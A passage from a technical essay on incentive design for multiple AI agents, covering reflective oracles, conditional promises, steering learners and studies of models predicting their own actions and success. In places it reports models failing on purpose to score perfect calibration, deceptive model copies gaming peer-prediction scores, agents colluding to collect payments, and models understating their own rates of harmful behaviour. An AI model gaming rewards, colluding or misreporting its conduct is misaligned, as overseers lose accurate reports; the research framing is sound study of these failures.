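Agents that predict each other perfectly can run into a contradiction even if they have unlimited computing power. Suppose each copy in the two-task game runs the other's program to see which task it will choose. The other program does the same, so neither ever finishes. Even if they could get the answer, each would have to choose the task that the other didn't, which is impossible because identical programs without randomness must choose the same task.

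*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) shows how randomness removes the contradiction. In computer science, an *oracle* is an imaginary device that answers questions a program may be unable to answer itself. A *reflective oracle* answers questions of the form "Does this program return 1 with probability greater than p?", even about programs that consult the same oracle. It must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

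A program could ask the oracle whether the program will return 1 more than half the time, then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always said yes, the program would always return 0, and if it always said no, the program would always return 1, so both answers would be wrong. But if the oracle says yes half the time, the program returns 1 exactly half the time, which is the one case where the oracle may answer at random.

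Fallenstein and colleagues use the oracle to build agents that follow causal decision theory. Such an agent chooses between two actions as follows:

1. It describes a program that would simulate the rest of the world under each action, with the other agents' programs included as they are. The program would return 1 more than half the time if the second action is better, and less than half the time if the first is.
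2. It doesn't run this program, which might never finish. It asks the oracle whether the program returns 1 more than half the time.
3. If the answer is yes, it takes the second action. Otherwise it takes the first.

The oracle's answers are correct exactly when every agent's action is a best reply to the others, so the agents play a Nash equilibrium. The oracle may answer at random only when an agent is indifferent between its actions, so an agent randomises only then. Every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle, so the 10/6 game has one oracle that leads both agents to A, another that leads both to B, and a third that makes each choose A with probability 3/8.

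In the two-task game, copies with identical programs ask the same question, so the oracle must give each the same probability of a yes. The only consistent probability is 50%, which again gives U = 0.5. If labels make their questions different, the oracle can send one copy to X and the other to Y.

An agent could also use the oracle to predict itself. Wyeth and colleagues describe a search that repeatedly halves the range of possible probabilities. An agent that takes A with probability 3/8 would ask whether its probability is above 1/2 and hear no, then ask about 1/4 and hear yes. It would get a random answer about 3/8 itself, but later questions would still bring it as close to 3/8 as it liked. (This agent earns only the common reward, since an accuracy score would end its indifference.)

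### Correlated answers

An ordinary reflective oracle randomises separately each time an agent asks. A correlated version draws all its answers from one joint distribution, and each answer must be right given that the oracle gave it. Causal agents that follow such an oracle play a correlated equilibrium instead of a Nash equilibrium.

In the 10/6 game, the correlated oracle could toss one coin and tell both agents A or both agents B. In the two-task game, it could randomly assign one agent to X and the other to Y, so that U is always 1. Mixing two valid correlated oracles always gives another valid one, which is not true of ordinary reflective oracles.

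In the correlated version, a question may not depend on its own answer, because that could produce the liar's contradiction. Two copies that asked the same question would get the same answer, so each one's reward would depend on the answer to its own question. The copies therefore again need labels, so that each asks a different question.

### Approaching the ideal

No ordinary program can compute a reflective oracle outright, but some reflective oracles are *limit-computable*, meaning that a program can produce a series of guesses that converges to each of the oracle's probabilities. Nobody can tell from the guesses so far how close the latest one is. Wyeth and colleagues credit a 2016 paper by Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein with the first such oracle, which handled programs with two possible outputs. Wyeth and colleagues extend the construction to any finite number of outputs, which suits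 agents with many actions.

They use it to solve the grain-of-truth problem for a very large set of strategies. The set contains every computable strategy and the best responses to any reasonable beliefs about which strategies in the set the other players are using. When Bayesian players with such beliefs play a known game repeatedly, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

If the players don't know the game, they may never try the actions that would correct a false belief. Wyeth and colleagues therefore have them use *Thompson sampling*, in which an agent picks an explanation at random, weighted by how likely each now seems, and acts for a while as if it were true. In any computable game, the probability that each player's strategy is within any given small margin of a best response then approaches 1.

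These players don't treat their own choices as evidence about the others, so they approach Nash equilibria. Meulemans and colleagues extend reflective oracles to agents that do treat their choices as evidence. As an alternative, they construct a predictor that can reason about universes whose inhabitants use the same predictor. Both constructions give embedded agents the grain of truth they need, with a prior that covers every computable universe and favours simpler ones. Under that prior, an agent's own policy always carries some information about the rest of its universe.

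## How can the principal choose among several honest outcomes?

When the reports are sealed, two agents that both predict and take B in the 10/6 game stay with B, the worse format, because neither gains by switching alone. Public reports or competition with a peer can make B unstable while leaving A stable, but only if the weight α is between 3 and 5. At other weights, a principal that wants A needs another method, and the one that uses the least reward is to promise a reward that it doesn't expect to have to give.

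### Conditional promises

Suppose the principal promises agent 1 a payment of 7 if it takes A while agent 2 takes B. Leaving out the accuracy score, agent 1 now earns:

| | Agent 2 takes A | Agent 2 takes B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 takes A** | 10 | 7 |
| **Agent 1 takes B** | 0 | 6 |

A is now *dominant* for agent 1, meaning it is the better action whatever agent 2 does. If agent 2 knows about the promise and expects agent 1 to respond to it, agent 2 also takes A, for a reward of 10 instead of 0. The principal pays nothing, because it only promised to pay for a mismatch. Any promise above 6 has the same effect.

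*K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) develops a general theory of such promises. The principal can only promise extra payments that depend on what everyone does. It cannot change the rules of the game, forbid actions or impose fines. The promised payments make the desired action dominant for every player. In the 10/6 game, the principal would therefore make agent 2 the same promise as agent 1, and agent 2 would no longer have to predict how agent 1 reasons.

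They prove that the price of securing an outcome this way is the sum of what each agent could gain by departing from it alone. The price is therefore zero exactly when the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. The principal pays nothing to secure "both take A", but to get agent 1 on A and agent 2 on B, it would have to pay 6 to agent 1 and 10 to agent 2 in every run.

Promises can also get agents to act differently from each other. In an example from Monderer and Tennenholtz, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast provider gets 6, an agent alone on the slow one gets 4, and sharing a provider halves what each agent gets. The principal promises to pay agent 1 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 10 if both choose the slow one. The fast provider is then the dominant choice for agent 1 and the slow one for agent 2, so they never share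 and the principal never pays. Two copies of one model could split two tasks in the same way, because the different promises would distinguish them.

The principal should announce its promise before it asks for predictions. Suppose α = 1 and both agents have already reported B with certainty. Taking A then lowers agent 1's score by 2, so the promise has to exceed 8 instead of 6. If it does, both agents switch to A and both predictions are wrong.

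### What a promise needs

Monderer and Tennenholtz assume that the principal sees every action and that the agents believe it will pay. The principal also has to know the payoffs well enough to decide how much to promise, though it can allow for uncertainty by promising more than it thinks necessary.

A very large promise is risky. If agent 2 takes B by mistake in 1% of runs, a promise of 7 costs the principal an average of 0.07 per run, while a promise of 1,000 costs 10. Monderer and Tennenholtz mention this danger and also warn about collusion. Suppose each agent is promised 30 for taking A while the other takes B. If they mismatch on purpose and take turns taking A, each earns an average of 15 per run instead of 10. This is worthwhile when the promise exceeds 20, so a principal that suspects collusion should keep it between 6 and 20.

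When an agent has private information, there can be no promise of bonuses that produces the behavior the principal wants. Monderer and Tennenholtz describe an agent that should take one action after some news and another action after different news, while the principal sees only the action. Against one of the partner's possible actions, the first action is the better choice after the first news only if its bonus is at least 7 higher than the second action's. After the other news, the second action is the better choice only if its bonus is at least 1 higher than the first action's. No pair of bonuses meets both conditions.

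The game with news, in which format A breaks on one day in ten, doesn't have this conflict. At α = 3, an agent whose partner always takes A loses 0.54 in expected score by planning to switch to B on news days. If the principal promises 6 to an agent that takes B while its partner takes A, the promise adds 0.6 on average to this plan, which outweighs the loss, so "always A" is no longer an equilibrium. The partner then does better by switching too, and once both switch, the principal owes nothing. The principal doesn't need to see the news, because on ordinary days the promised 6 is less than the 10 that an agent gets by matching on A.

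### Unequal rewards

The promise to agent 1 alone treats two identical agents differently. It gives agent 1 a reason to move whatever its partner does, and the partner then follows. Economists call this *divide and conquer*. It can save money when the principal has to make real payments, for instance because the principal can't see which agent did what.

Suppose two agents each do one part of a job, and the principal sees only whether the whole job succeeds. An agent that makes an effort, at a private cost of 1, always gets its part right, while one that makes no effort gets it right half the time. The job therefore succeeds 100% of the time if both make an effort, 50% if one does and 25% if neither does. The principal gives each agent a bonus when the job succeeds.

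With a bonus of just over 2 each, both agents trying is an equilibrium, because an agent that stops trying loses slightly more than 1 in expected bonus and saves only 1 in effort. But "nobody tries" is also an equilibrium, because an agent that starts trying alone raises the chance of success by only 25 percentage points, which is worth about 0.5 to it, while the effort costs it 1. To remove this second equilibrium with equal bonuses, the principal has to offer each agent just over 4, or about 8 in total. If the principal instead offers just over 4 to agent 1 only, agent 1 tries whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 then needs only just over 2, because it knows its partner will try, and the total falls to about 6. With three agents, the unequal bonuses are 8, 4 and 2, for a total of 14, compared with 24 for equal ones.

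*Incentives and Discrimination* (Winter, 2003) analyses schemes of this kind, in which the principal wants effort by everyone to be the only equilibrium. The cheapest scheme gives every agent a different reward if and only if the work has increasing returns, meaning that one agent's effort adds more when others also make an effort. Winter also finds that tiny differences between agents can lead to large differences in reward. In the two-agent example, if effort costs agent 1 1.00 and agent 2 1.01, the cheapest scheme gives the larger bonus to the agent with the lower cost, so agent 1 gets 4 and agent 2 gets 2.02.

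A principal that trains its own agents saves no money by giving a reward of 6 instead of 8, because the reward is just a number. It could give both agents the larger bonus. Paying less matters when other firms supply the agents and charge for their work.

### Recommendations

A principal can also tell each agent what to do. If it sends "take A" to both agents in the 10/6 game, it is an equilibrium for both to obey. More generally, the principal can draw its recommendations at random from any correlated equilibrium, and no agent gains by being the only one to disobey. The principal can therefore give two agents different tasks and vary which agent gets which.

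But ignoring the recommendation is an equilibrium too. If both agents expect each other to take B whatever the principal recommends, both take B. A recommendation works only if each agent thinks its partner will follow it with probability above 3/8. A recommendation may still be enough for agents that reason from instructions, since it gives them an obvious outcome to expect.

Self-predictions let the principal see whether the agents will obey its recommendations before they act. The principal sends the recommendations first and then asks each agent to predict its own action. An honest agent told to take A reports A with certainty if it will obey, and reports B if it will take B instead. If one agent reports A and the other reports B, the principal can expect a mismatch.

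If an agent predicts its action before receiving a random recommendation of A or B, it could report a 50% chance of each whether it always obeys or ignores the recommendation and tosses its own coin. The principal should therefore ask how likely the agent is to take A if told A and how likely if told B, as with the agents' forecasts of each other. The principal can score only the answer for the recommendation it sends, so it should sometimes recommend A and sometimes B.

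Monderer and Tennenholtz combine recommendations with promises. An agent receives a large payment if it obeys and at least one other agent doesn't, and nothing extra if everyone obeys. This makes obeying a dominant strategy, so the principal can secure any correlated equilibrium without paying. The principal does the randomising itself, so it no longer has to see how the agents randomise. Their general formula sets the payment at one more than twice the largest payoff in the game. In the 10/6 game this is 21, slightly above the point at which agents gain by colluding. If the principal only recommends matching formats, a promise just above 10 is enough.

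### Paying agents while they learn

Agents that learn by trial and error cannot respond to a promised payment they have never received. If two agents always take B, neither receives the payment for taking A when the other takes B, so the promise cannot affect what they learn. The principal therefore has to expect to make some payments while the agents learn.

In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) work out how large these payments need to be. An agent's *regret* is how much more total reward the best single action would have earned over the same rounds than the agent did. A *no-regret* learner's average regret per round shrinks to zero, as it does for many standard learning algorithms. An agent that has stopped exploring may not meet this condition.

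For games in which all agents choose once and simultaneously, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the method is as follows:

1. The principal picks a target equilibrium in which no agent randomises.
2. In every round, it gives each agent that takes its target action a small bonus.
3. If at least one of the other agents departed from the target, it adds 1 to that payment.

The added 1 makes up for whatever the agent lost because of the others, so the target action is better than any other by at least the small bonus, whatever the others do. An agent that kept departing from it would build up regret, so departures must become rare. A larger bonus makes them rare sooner but requires larger payments. Zhang, Farina and colleagues balance speed against payment by making the bonus proportional to the square root of the agents' average regret. For typical learners, the bounds on the average payment and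 on the share of rounds off target both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/4), where T is the number of rounds, so running sixteen times as many rounds halves them.

In the 10/6 game, the earlier promise of 7 to each agent is enough without the small bonus. With that promise, taking A earns an agent at least 1 more than taking B in every round. If an agent's total regret is at most 10√T, it takes B in at most 10√T rounds, which is 10% of the first 10,000 and 1% of the first million. The principal pays an agent only when that agent's partner takes B, so the average payment to each is at most 0.70 per round over 10,000 rounds and 0.07 over a million. The accuracy score doesn't change these limits if each agent learns its report and its action together, because predicting A can earn the full score just as predicting B can.

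The average payment can shrink to zero, but no fixed budget can cover the total. Zhang, Farina and colleagues show this with a two-agent coordination game in which the learners stay on the worse outcome whenever it remains an equilibrium. When the payments would make them leave it, they choose actions that earn a substantial payment. This can happen only a limited number of times before the principal runs out of money, and the learners then return to the worse outcome for good. They are as unhelpful as the no-regret condition allows, with regret that stays within the permitted limit throughout. Ordinary learners that had moved to A in the 10/6 game would have no reason to return to B when the payments stopped.

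Tasks with several steps are harder to steer because the principal sees what the agents did but not what they would have done in situations that never arose. In the counterexample by Zhang, Farina and colleagues, the players all do best if they hunt a stag together, but each can safely hunt a hare alone. If they are all hunting hares, the principal has to reward a player for trying the stag, but it must avoid paying that reward forever once they all hunt the stag. It can tell these two cases apart only in a situation that arises very rarely, so the payment there has to be enormous. No fixed cap on the payment per round works for every such game. If the cap can grow with T, steering is possible, but the guarantee improves much more slowly, and halving the average payment takes 256 times as many rounds.

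The principal can't rely on self-predictions for the missing information, which is what each agent would do in the situations that didn't arise. If payments depend on the answers, an agent gains by predicting the target action, and no accuracy score can penalise a false answer about a situation that never occurs.

Zhang, Farina and colleagues tested a standard learning algorithm on benchmark games, including a simplified form of poker, and found that much smaller payments were usually enough. In most of the games, the learners reached the exact target with a constant payment cap of 8 or less.

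Payments alone also fail if the target equilibrium requires agents to randomise. Adding recommendations solves this for every correlated equilibrium, because the principal can then steer the agents toward obeying, which doesn't require them to randomise. Zhang, Farina and colleagues show that a principal who sees the agents' full strategies can also calculate the best equilibrium while steering toward it.

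*A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues, 2025) studies targets that aren't equilibria. Two players decide whether to invest without knowing whether conditions are good, and a mediator who does know can send them signals. Even combined with signals, vanishing payments can fail to bring the players to the mediator's target, and the mediator may have to keep paying a constant amount per round. This agrees with Monderer and Tennenholtz's price formula, under which only equilibria are free. Good information before the first round speeds up learning, but only by a constant factor.

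### When the principal doesn't know what the agents want

A principal that calculates the common reward knows how much reward it gives, but its agents may also care about other things. In the earlier experiments, some language models gave up part of their own payoff to protect a partner. A promise based only on the official payoffs could therefore be too small.

*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen et al., 2025) shows how a principal can learn agents' preferences. With one agent, the principal first offers the same payment for every action. After each round, it lowers the payments for the actions the agent favours and raises the others. Eventually, the average payments offset the agent's preferences. If the average payment for B is 4 higher than for A, the agent values A 4 more than B.

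The method by Zhang, Chen and colleagues works for any no-regret learner because it averages over the whole period. A simpler method would raise the payment for B until the agent started taking it, but the point at which the agent switches can be misleading because a learner responds to past payments as well as current ones.

When there are several agents, the principal studies one at a time. It recommends an action to each of the others and pays them well for obeying, so that the agent it is studying faces a known combination of actions. It repeats this for every combination and every agent. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that the number of rounds must grow at least roughly in proportion to the number of agents times the number of joint combinations of actions. Ten agents have 1,024 joint combinations if each has two actions, and more than a billion if each has eight.

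Once the principal knows the agents' preferences, it can steer the agents toward the equilibrium worth most to it after payments. Zhang, Chen and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee more than this in the long run, even if the principal knows the preferences from the start. They leave open whether a principal could steer agents without first learning all their preferences.

Two papers from 2026 combine learning and steering. In *Incentive Design without Hypergradients* (2026), the principal doesn't know how the agents learn and changes its incentives more slowly than they adapt. In *Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) estimate the agents' preferences from their responses and set incentives that make the best outcome for the group the only equilibrium. The payments sum to zero, so any bonus to one agent is paid by others.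 Their games have quadratic costs and linear dynamics, so the method doesn't directly apply to a choice between two file formats.

### Cooperative oracles

In all these schemes, the principal changes the agents' rewards or what they are told. A more theoretical proposal keeps the rewards the same and changes how the agents' predictions of one another are selected. The 10/6 game has a reflective oracle for each of its three equilibria, and all three give correct answers. A *cooperative oracle* is a reflective oracle that is *Pareto optimal* for the players in a game, which means that no other consistent set of answers would make one player better off without making another worse off. In the 10/6 game, only the oracle that leads both agents to choose A meets this condition.

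The definition has to specify whose rewards count. If a prisoner's dilemma includes a jailer who wants the prisoners to serve as long as possible but can't influence them, every outcome is Pareto optimal, because whatever helps a prisoner hurts the jailer. Under the proposal, whose rewards count therefore depends on which players' programs query the oracle about which other players. The jailer's reward depends on the prisoners' choices, but their choices and rewards don't depend on the jailer, so the jailer's reward doesn't count in their game. For some infinite chains of players, this ordering leaves no oracle that is optimal for everyone, so the definition accepts a limit of optimal oracles instead.

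A cooperative oracle can choose only among outcomes that the agents' own decision rules allow. If both players in a prisoner's dilemma take their best reply, mutual defection is the only consistent outcome. If each player instead cooperates with the same probability as the other, any shared probability is consistent, and the oracle picks 100%. But this rule fails against a player who always cooperates one percentage point less than its partner, down to a minimum of zero, because the only consistent outcome is then that neither ever cooperates. Nobody has found a decision rule that reliably leads to cooperation without being open to exploitation in some other game.

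Agents with a common reward mostly have no conflict with each other, but the oracle still ranks outcomes by the agents' total payoff, which includes their accuracy scores. In the game with news, if the principal pools the scores of two agents, a cooperative oracle would choose "always A" once α exceeds 2.22, even though that outcome gives a lower common reward.

The proof that cooperative oracles exist doesn't provide a way to train agents to behave as if they had one. In a small game, a principal could imitate a cooperative oracle by listing the outcomes in which every report is honest, recommending the one with the highest U, and backing the recommendation with promises. Zhang, Farina and colleagues note that a computer can find the best equilibrium with recommendations in time polynomial in the size of the game. But that size includes every course that play could take, and agents that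 work together for a whole day have far too many possible courses to list.

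## How well do trained models predict their own actions?

An agent can report its action distribution honestly only if it knows that distribution. Language models have to acquire this knowledge, and tests suggest that they have much less of it than the theory assumes.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked language models to predict features of their own answers to a prompt. For example, a model might have to predict the second letter of the answer it would give if asked for the next animal in a list. It had to do this without writing out any reasoning. Binder and colleagues then ran the prompt and compared the model's actual answer with its prediction. At first, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. After *fine-tuning* (further training) on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 49.4% of the time on new datasets,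 up from 32.6%.

They also trained each model on the same number of examples of another model's behaviour.

| Target model | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model's predictions |
|---|---|---|
| **Llama 70B** | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| **GPT-4o** | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

More examples barely helped the outsider. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%.

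A principal wants probabilities, and the training improved those too. On the animal task, the average gap between Llama's predicted and actual frequencies fell from 23.0 points to 8.7, compared with 21.3 for the outside model. This is surprising because the training examples contained only each model's most likely answer. Predictions also partly adjusted to changes in behaviour. When Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to answer more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

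Training a model to predict itself could also make its behaviour more predictable, as rewarding accurate predictions does in theory. Binder and colleagues checked for this by choosing prompts on which the model's behaviour varied about as much after training as before, and their results held.

The ability was narrow. Models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when asked about a long output, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user challenged it (76.5% versus 74.5%). The training also did not clearly improve models' ability to coordinate with copies of themselves.

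Researchers disagree about what explains the advantage in self-prediction. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) argues that it could come from differences between the two models, such as their training data, rather than from a model's access to its own internals. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work in which models predicted similar models better than dissimilar ones, and predicted themselves no better than expected from similarity alone. The dispute matters mainly when a principal is choosing a forecaster. If similarity explains the advantage, a copy of the agent could forecast the agent's actions as well as the agent can.

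### Answers about AI agents in general

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can predict how often they behave in certain ways. Its nine evaluations covered behaviour such as lying under pressure and exploiting flaws in a reward. One measured how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user pushes back, and the model had to predict this rate for each school or university subject. The twelve model configurations tested included Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each with and without reasoning.

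The table shows how well various predictions tracked a model's measured rates. A correlation of 1 would mean they tracked the rates perfectly, and 0 would mean they didn't track them at all.

| Prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| **The model on itself, from a description of the situation** | 0.04 |
| **The model on itself, after seeing its own record in other situations** | 0.19 |
| **A different model, after seeing the same record** | 0.28 |
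| **The model on itself, after seeing the exact test items** | 0.24 |
| **The model on AI agents in general, after seeing the exact test items** | 0.28 |
| **Other models on themselves, after seeing the exact test items** | 0.35 |
| **The other models' measured behaviour** | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself worked no better than asking it about AI agents in general. Some behaviours vary little between models, so self-knowledge could add little there. But models differ a great deal on two tests of whether agents follow a policy, and the correlations for plain self-reports on those tests were still only 0.01 and 0.08. The frontier models' self-reports were not detectably better than smaller models', although the comparison was too imprecise to rule out a small improvement.

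The first-person question changed the answers only for harmful behaviours, where models gave rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic agent. A principal that asks "How likely are you to skip the tests?" should therefore expect too low an answer, even from an agent that has nothing to gain by giving one.

Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of their own behaviour. The models learned to predict this behaviour, but the training also changed it, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before. The principal could measure the new behaviour and train again, as in the repeated revision of published reports described earlier. Repeating this would lead to honest predictions only if each round changed the behaviour less than the last. Blandfort and Pawar report the problem after a single round.

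Blandfort and Pawar's results look much worse than those of Binder and colleagues, but the tasks differ. Binder and colleagues asked models to predict their response to one specific prompt, which a model might do by simulating that response internally. Blandfort and Pawar asked about rates across many prompts, and they suggest that no single run of the network contains such a rate. The principal's question is closer to the second task, because an agent that reports before the news arrives has to combine what it would do after each possible piece of news.

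### Forecasting success

An agent's forecast of its own success is a special case of self-prediction, in which the agent states the probability that it will do something that completes the task. This is partly a forecast about the world, since an agent may know exactly what code it will write without knowing whether the code will pass the tests.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to predict their success on 1,140 short Python tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

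In a second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine work contracts in a row. A completed contract earned $1 and a failed one cost $1, and the model could solve half of the tasks. After seeing its own failures, Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to accept only about half of the contracts. GPT-4.1's behavior hardly changed, and its profit stayed near zero. All the models continued to estimate their average chance of success at above 50%.

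The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so the poor results came mainly from the estimates. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that stronger models' decisions follow more closely from the beliefs implied by their answers to probability questions. But many of the larger models in the contract experiment were averse to risk, so they might move their self-predictions towards 50/50, like the cautious worker described earlier.

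Prediction errors are larger on longer tasks. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software tasks. A second agent, built on the same model, then inspected the finished work and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.2-Codex** | 73% | 35% |
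| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 77% | 22% |
| **Claude Opus 4.5** | 61% | 27% |

An agent that forecast a 73% chance of success on every task and succeeded at 35% of them would average 0.26 under the quadratic score. It would average 0.50 if it forecast 50% every time.

A principal could correct a constant bias itself. For GPT-5.2-Codex, a standard statistical adjustment reduced the *calibration error*, the average gap between the stated chance of success and the actual frequency, from 0.42 to 0.01. Without the adjustment, the error was still 0.30 when the agent searched for bugs first. But the adjustment doesn't help the principal identify which tasks will fail. In random pairs of one success and one failure, GPT-5.2-Codex gave the success the higher estimate only 58% of the time, so its corrected forecasts would mostly stay near 35%. Estimates made before the work began did slightly better, at 62%,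 though the difference could be due to chance.

Forecasts made during the work were no more dependable. Kaddour and colleagues showed the estimating agents progressively more of an attempt. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, but it fell for successful attempts as well as failed ones. Barkan and colleagues found the opposite trend on different software tasks, where the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident about their own success as they worked. A principal that asks for updates cannot assume that later forecasts are better. Most of the models in these two studies date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

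### Adding an accuracy score to the task reward

The models in those studies had not trained for accurate forecasts of success. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to answer questions and then state its confidence q that the answer was correct. The reward was

Y − (q − Y)²,

where Y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the *Brier score*, which for two outcomes is the quadratic score on a different scale. The formula has the same shape as the principal's U + α · S, with α = 0.5 and a constant left out.

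The model might do better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting 0% confidence, because its forecast would then be perfect. This would be the same trade as "always A" in the game with news, where agents give up some common reward to become easier to predict.

With this formula, the trade never pays. If an answer has a chance p of being correct and the model reports p, the expected penalty is p(1 − p), and the expected reward is

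p − p(1 − p) = p².

A deliberate failure earns 0, while an honest attempt with a 60% chance of success earns 0.36. A higher chance of success always means a higher reward, so the model gets the most reward by giving its most promising answer and reporting its confidence honestly.

The result depends on the penalty's weight, β. An honest attempt earns p − βp(1 − p), which is negative when p is below 1 − 1/β. At β = 2, the model should therefore fail on purpose whenever its best answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. At β = 4, the threshold is 75%.

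Damani and colleagues prove a general version. Let L(p, Y) be the penalty for reporting p when the outcome is Y. A reward of λ for success, combined with a proper penalty, favours the answer most likely to be correct if and only if

L(p, 1) − L(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p.

For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2p, which is never above 1, so λ = 1 is enough. Any proper penalty works with a large enough λ if this difference has an upper limit. For the logarithmic score, the difference grows without limit as p approaches zero. With λ = 1 and the natural logarithm, deliberate failure scores higher than an honest attempt unless the chance of success is above about 65%.

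One experiment used a guessing game with five options of unknown probability. The model saw up to five past draws and had to predict the next one. It could also answer "−1", which was always wrong, and report zero confidence. Under the logarithmic score, it learned to answer "−1" nearly every time, so its calibration was perfect but its accuracy fell to zero. Under the Brier score, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time.

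The main experiments used HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require combining facts from several passages.

| What training rewarded | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct answers only** | 63.0% | 0.37 |
| **Correct answers and the Brier score** | 62.1% | 0.03 |
| **Correct answers and the logarithmic score** | 59.5% | 0.07 |
| **The Brier score only** | 0% | 0.00 |
| **The Brier score only, applied just to the confidence statement and the analysis before it** | 62.0% | 0.08 |

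Training with the Brier score greatly improved calibration with little loss of accuracy. The improvement carried over to six other datasets, but the calibration error there was still large, at 0.21 compared with 0.46 for the model trained only on correct answers.

The logarithmic score didn't lead to deliberate failure here. Damani and colleagues think the result depends on the data and model size. The guessing game's prompt also told the model that it could answer "−1" with zero confidence, which may have made that strategy easier to discover.

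The runs in the last two rows started from a model that had already learned to answer correctly. When the Brier score was the only reward and applied to everything the model wrote, it unlearned this and gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. When the score applied only to the confidence statement and the analysis, the model stayed accurate. This supports the earlier advice to train the report and the behaviour separately, although the combined reward gave better calibration in this experiment.

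The model stated its confidence after it had answered, so its report could not affect the answer. In the principal's scheme, an agent reports first and may then choose a worse action that matches its report to protect its score.

### A forecast at every step

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) comes closer to this order of events. An agent with 7 billion parameters works on household tasks in ALFWorld, a simulated environment that it controls by text. At each step, it chooses an action and states the probability that it will eventually complete the task, so most of its actions come after its first forecast. Training rewards both success and the accuracy of every forecast.

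The calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12, and the agent completed no fewer tasks. Forecasts in the first three steps also separated successes from failures better. A control agent that had learned only to format its forecasts correctly showed little improvement of this kind. Hathidara trained each version only once, so the exact differences between versions are uncertain.

Most of the improvement came from recognising difficult tasks. From its first step, the trained agent could predict which tasks it was likely to fail, but it had trouble distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. A principal could use these forecasts to decide which tasks to hand to a person, but they would be less useful for detecting when a particular attempt has gone wrong.

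One version of the reward adds a small bonus for forecasts near 50% to keep the agent from always reporting 0% or 100%. The bonus makes the combined score improper, so honest forecasts don't always score best. With the weights that Hathidara used, an agent certain to fail scores best by reporting 14%, and one certain to succeed by reporting 86%.

Adding up penalties over many forecasts can also give an agent a reason to fail on purpose. Hathidara's training gives success the same weight as the forecast at each step. Suppose a principal instead added up the Brier penalties from twenty steps and subtracted the total from a single reward of 1 for success. If the agent's chance of success stayed the same until the last step, it would score higher by failing on purpose, and predicting that failure, at any task with less than a 95% chance of success. Averaging the penalties over the steps avoids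 this.

### Models that help predict one another

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) use peer prediction to train and evaluate language models without an answer key. Several models answer the same question. A small "expert" model then estimates how likely one model's answer is, first without seeing any other answer and then after reading a second model's. The second model's reward is

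log P(first answer | second answer) − log P(first answer).

If reading the second answer raises the probability the expert assigns to the first answer from 20% to 50%, the reward is about 0.92. An answer that misleads the expert about what others will say earns a negative reward.

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then used peer-prediction scores to pair better answers with worse ones, and trained the model on 120,000 of these pairs. The model recovered most of its lost accuracy, even though the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on grades from a 7-billion-parameter judge worked less well.

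They also evaluated Llama models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters on about 37,000 questions from 85 domains. The larger models tended to get higher scores, although the expert had only 7 billion parameters. The correlation between scores and correct answers was 0.80 in mathematics but −0.56 in general knowledge, so the method can favour wrong answers.

Scoring can also fail when several models are dishonest. In one test with four copies of a model, a single deceptive copy scored worse than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored better. The problem was less severe with a much smaller expert. Honest copies of one model could also share a mistake, and an answer that repeats it would help the expert predict the other copies' answers.

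These experiments are about answers to questions, not actions. The models don't share a reward for a joint task, and none of them outputs a probability that it will take a particular action.

None of the experiments described here tests the principal's whole scheme. Hathidara's comes closest because it combines a task reward with a score for forecasts made while the agent still has choices to make. But it involves only one agent, which forecasts success rather than its next action. In the two-agent experiments in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, payoffs depend on both agents, but neither agent makes forecasts. Hudson's competing forecasters influence a decision-maker but take no actions. IBM's Blue Sheets scored people's forecasts of their own team's work, but used a flawed formula.

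The thresholds for the game with news, such as 4.44 and 2.22, therefore come only from calculation. An experimenter could test them by training pairs of agents on that game with different score weights and counting how often the agents still switch to format B when A breaks.
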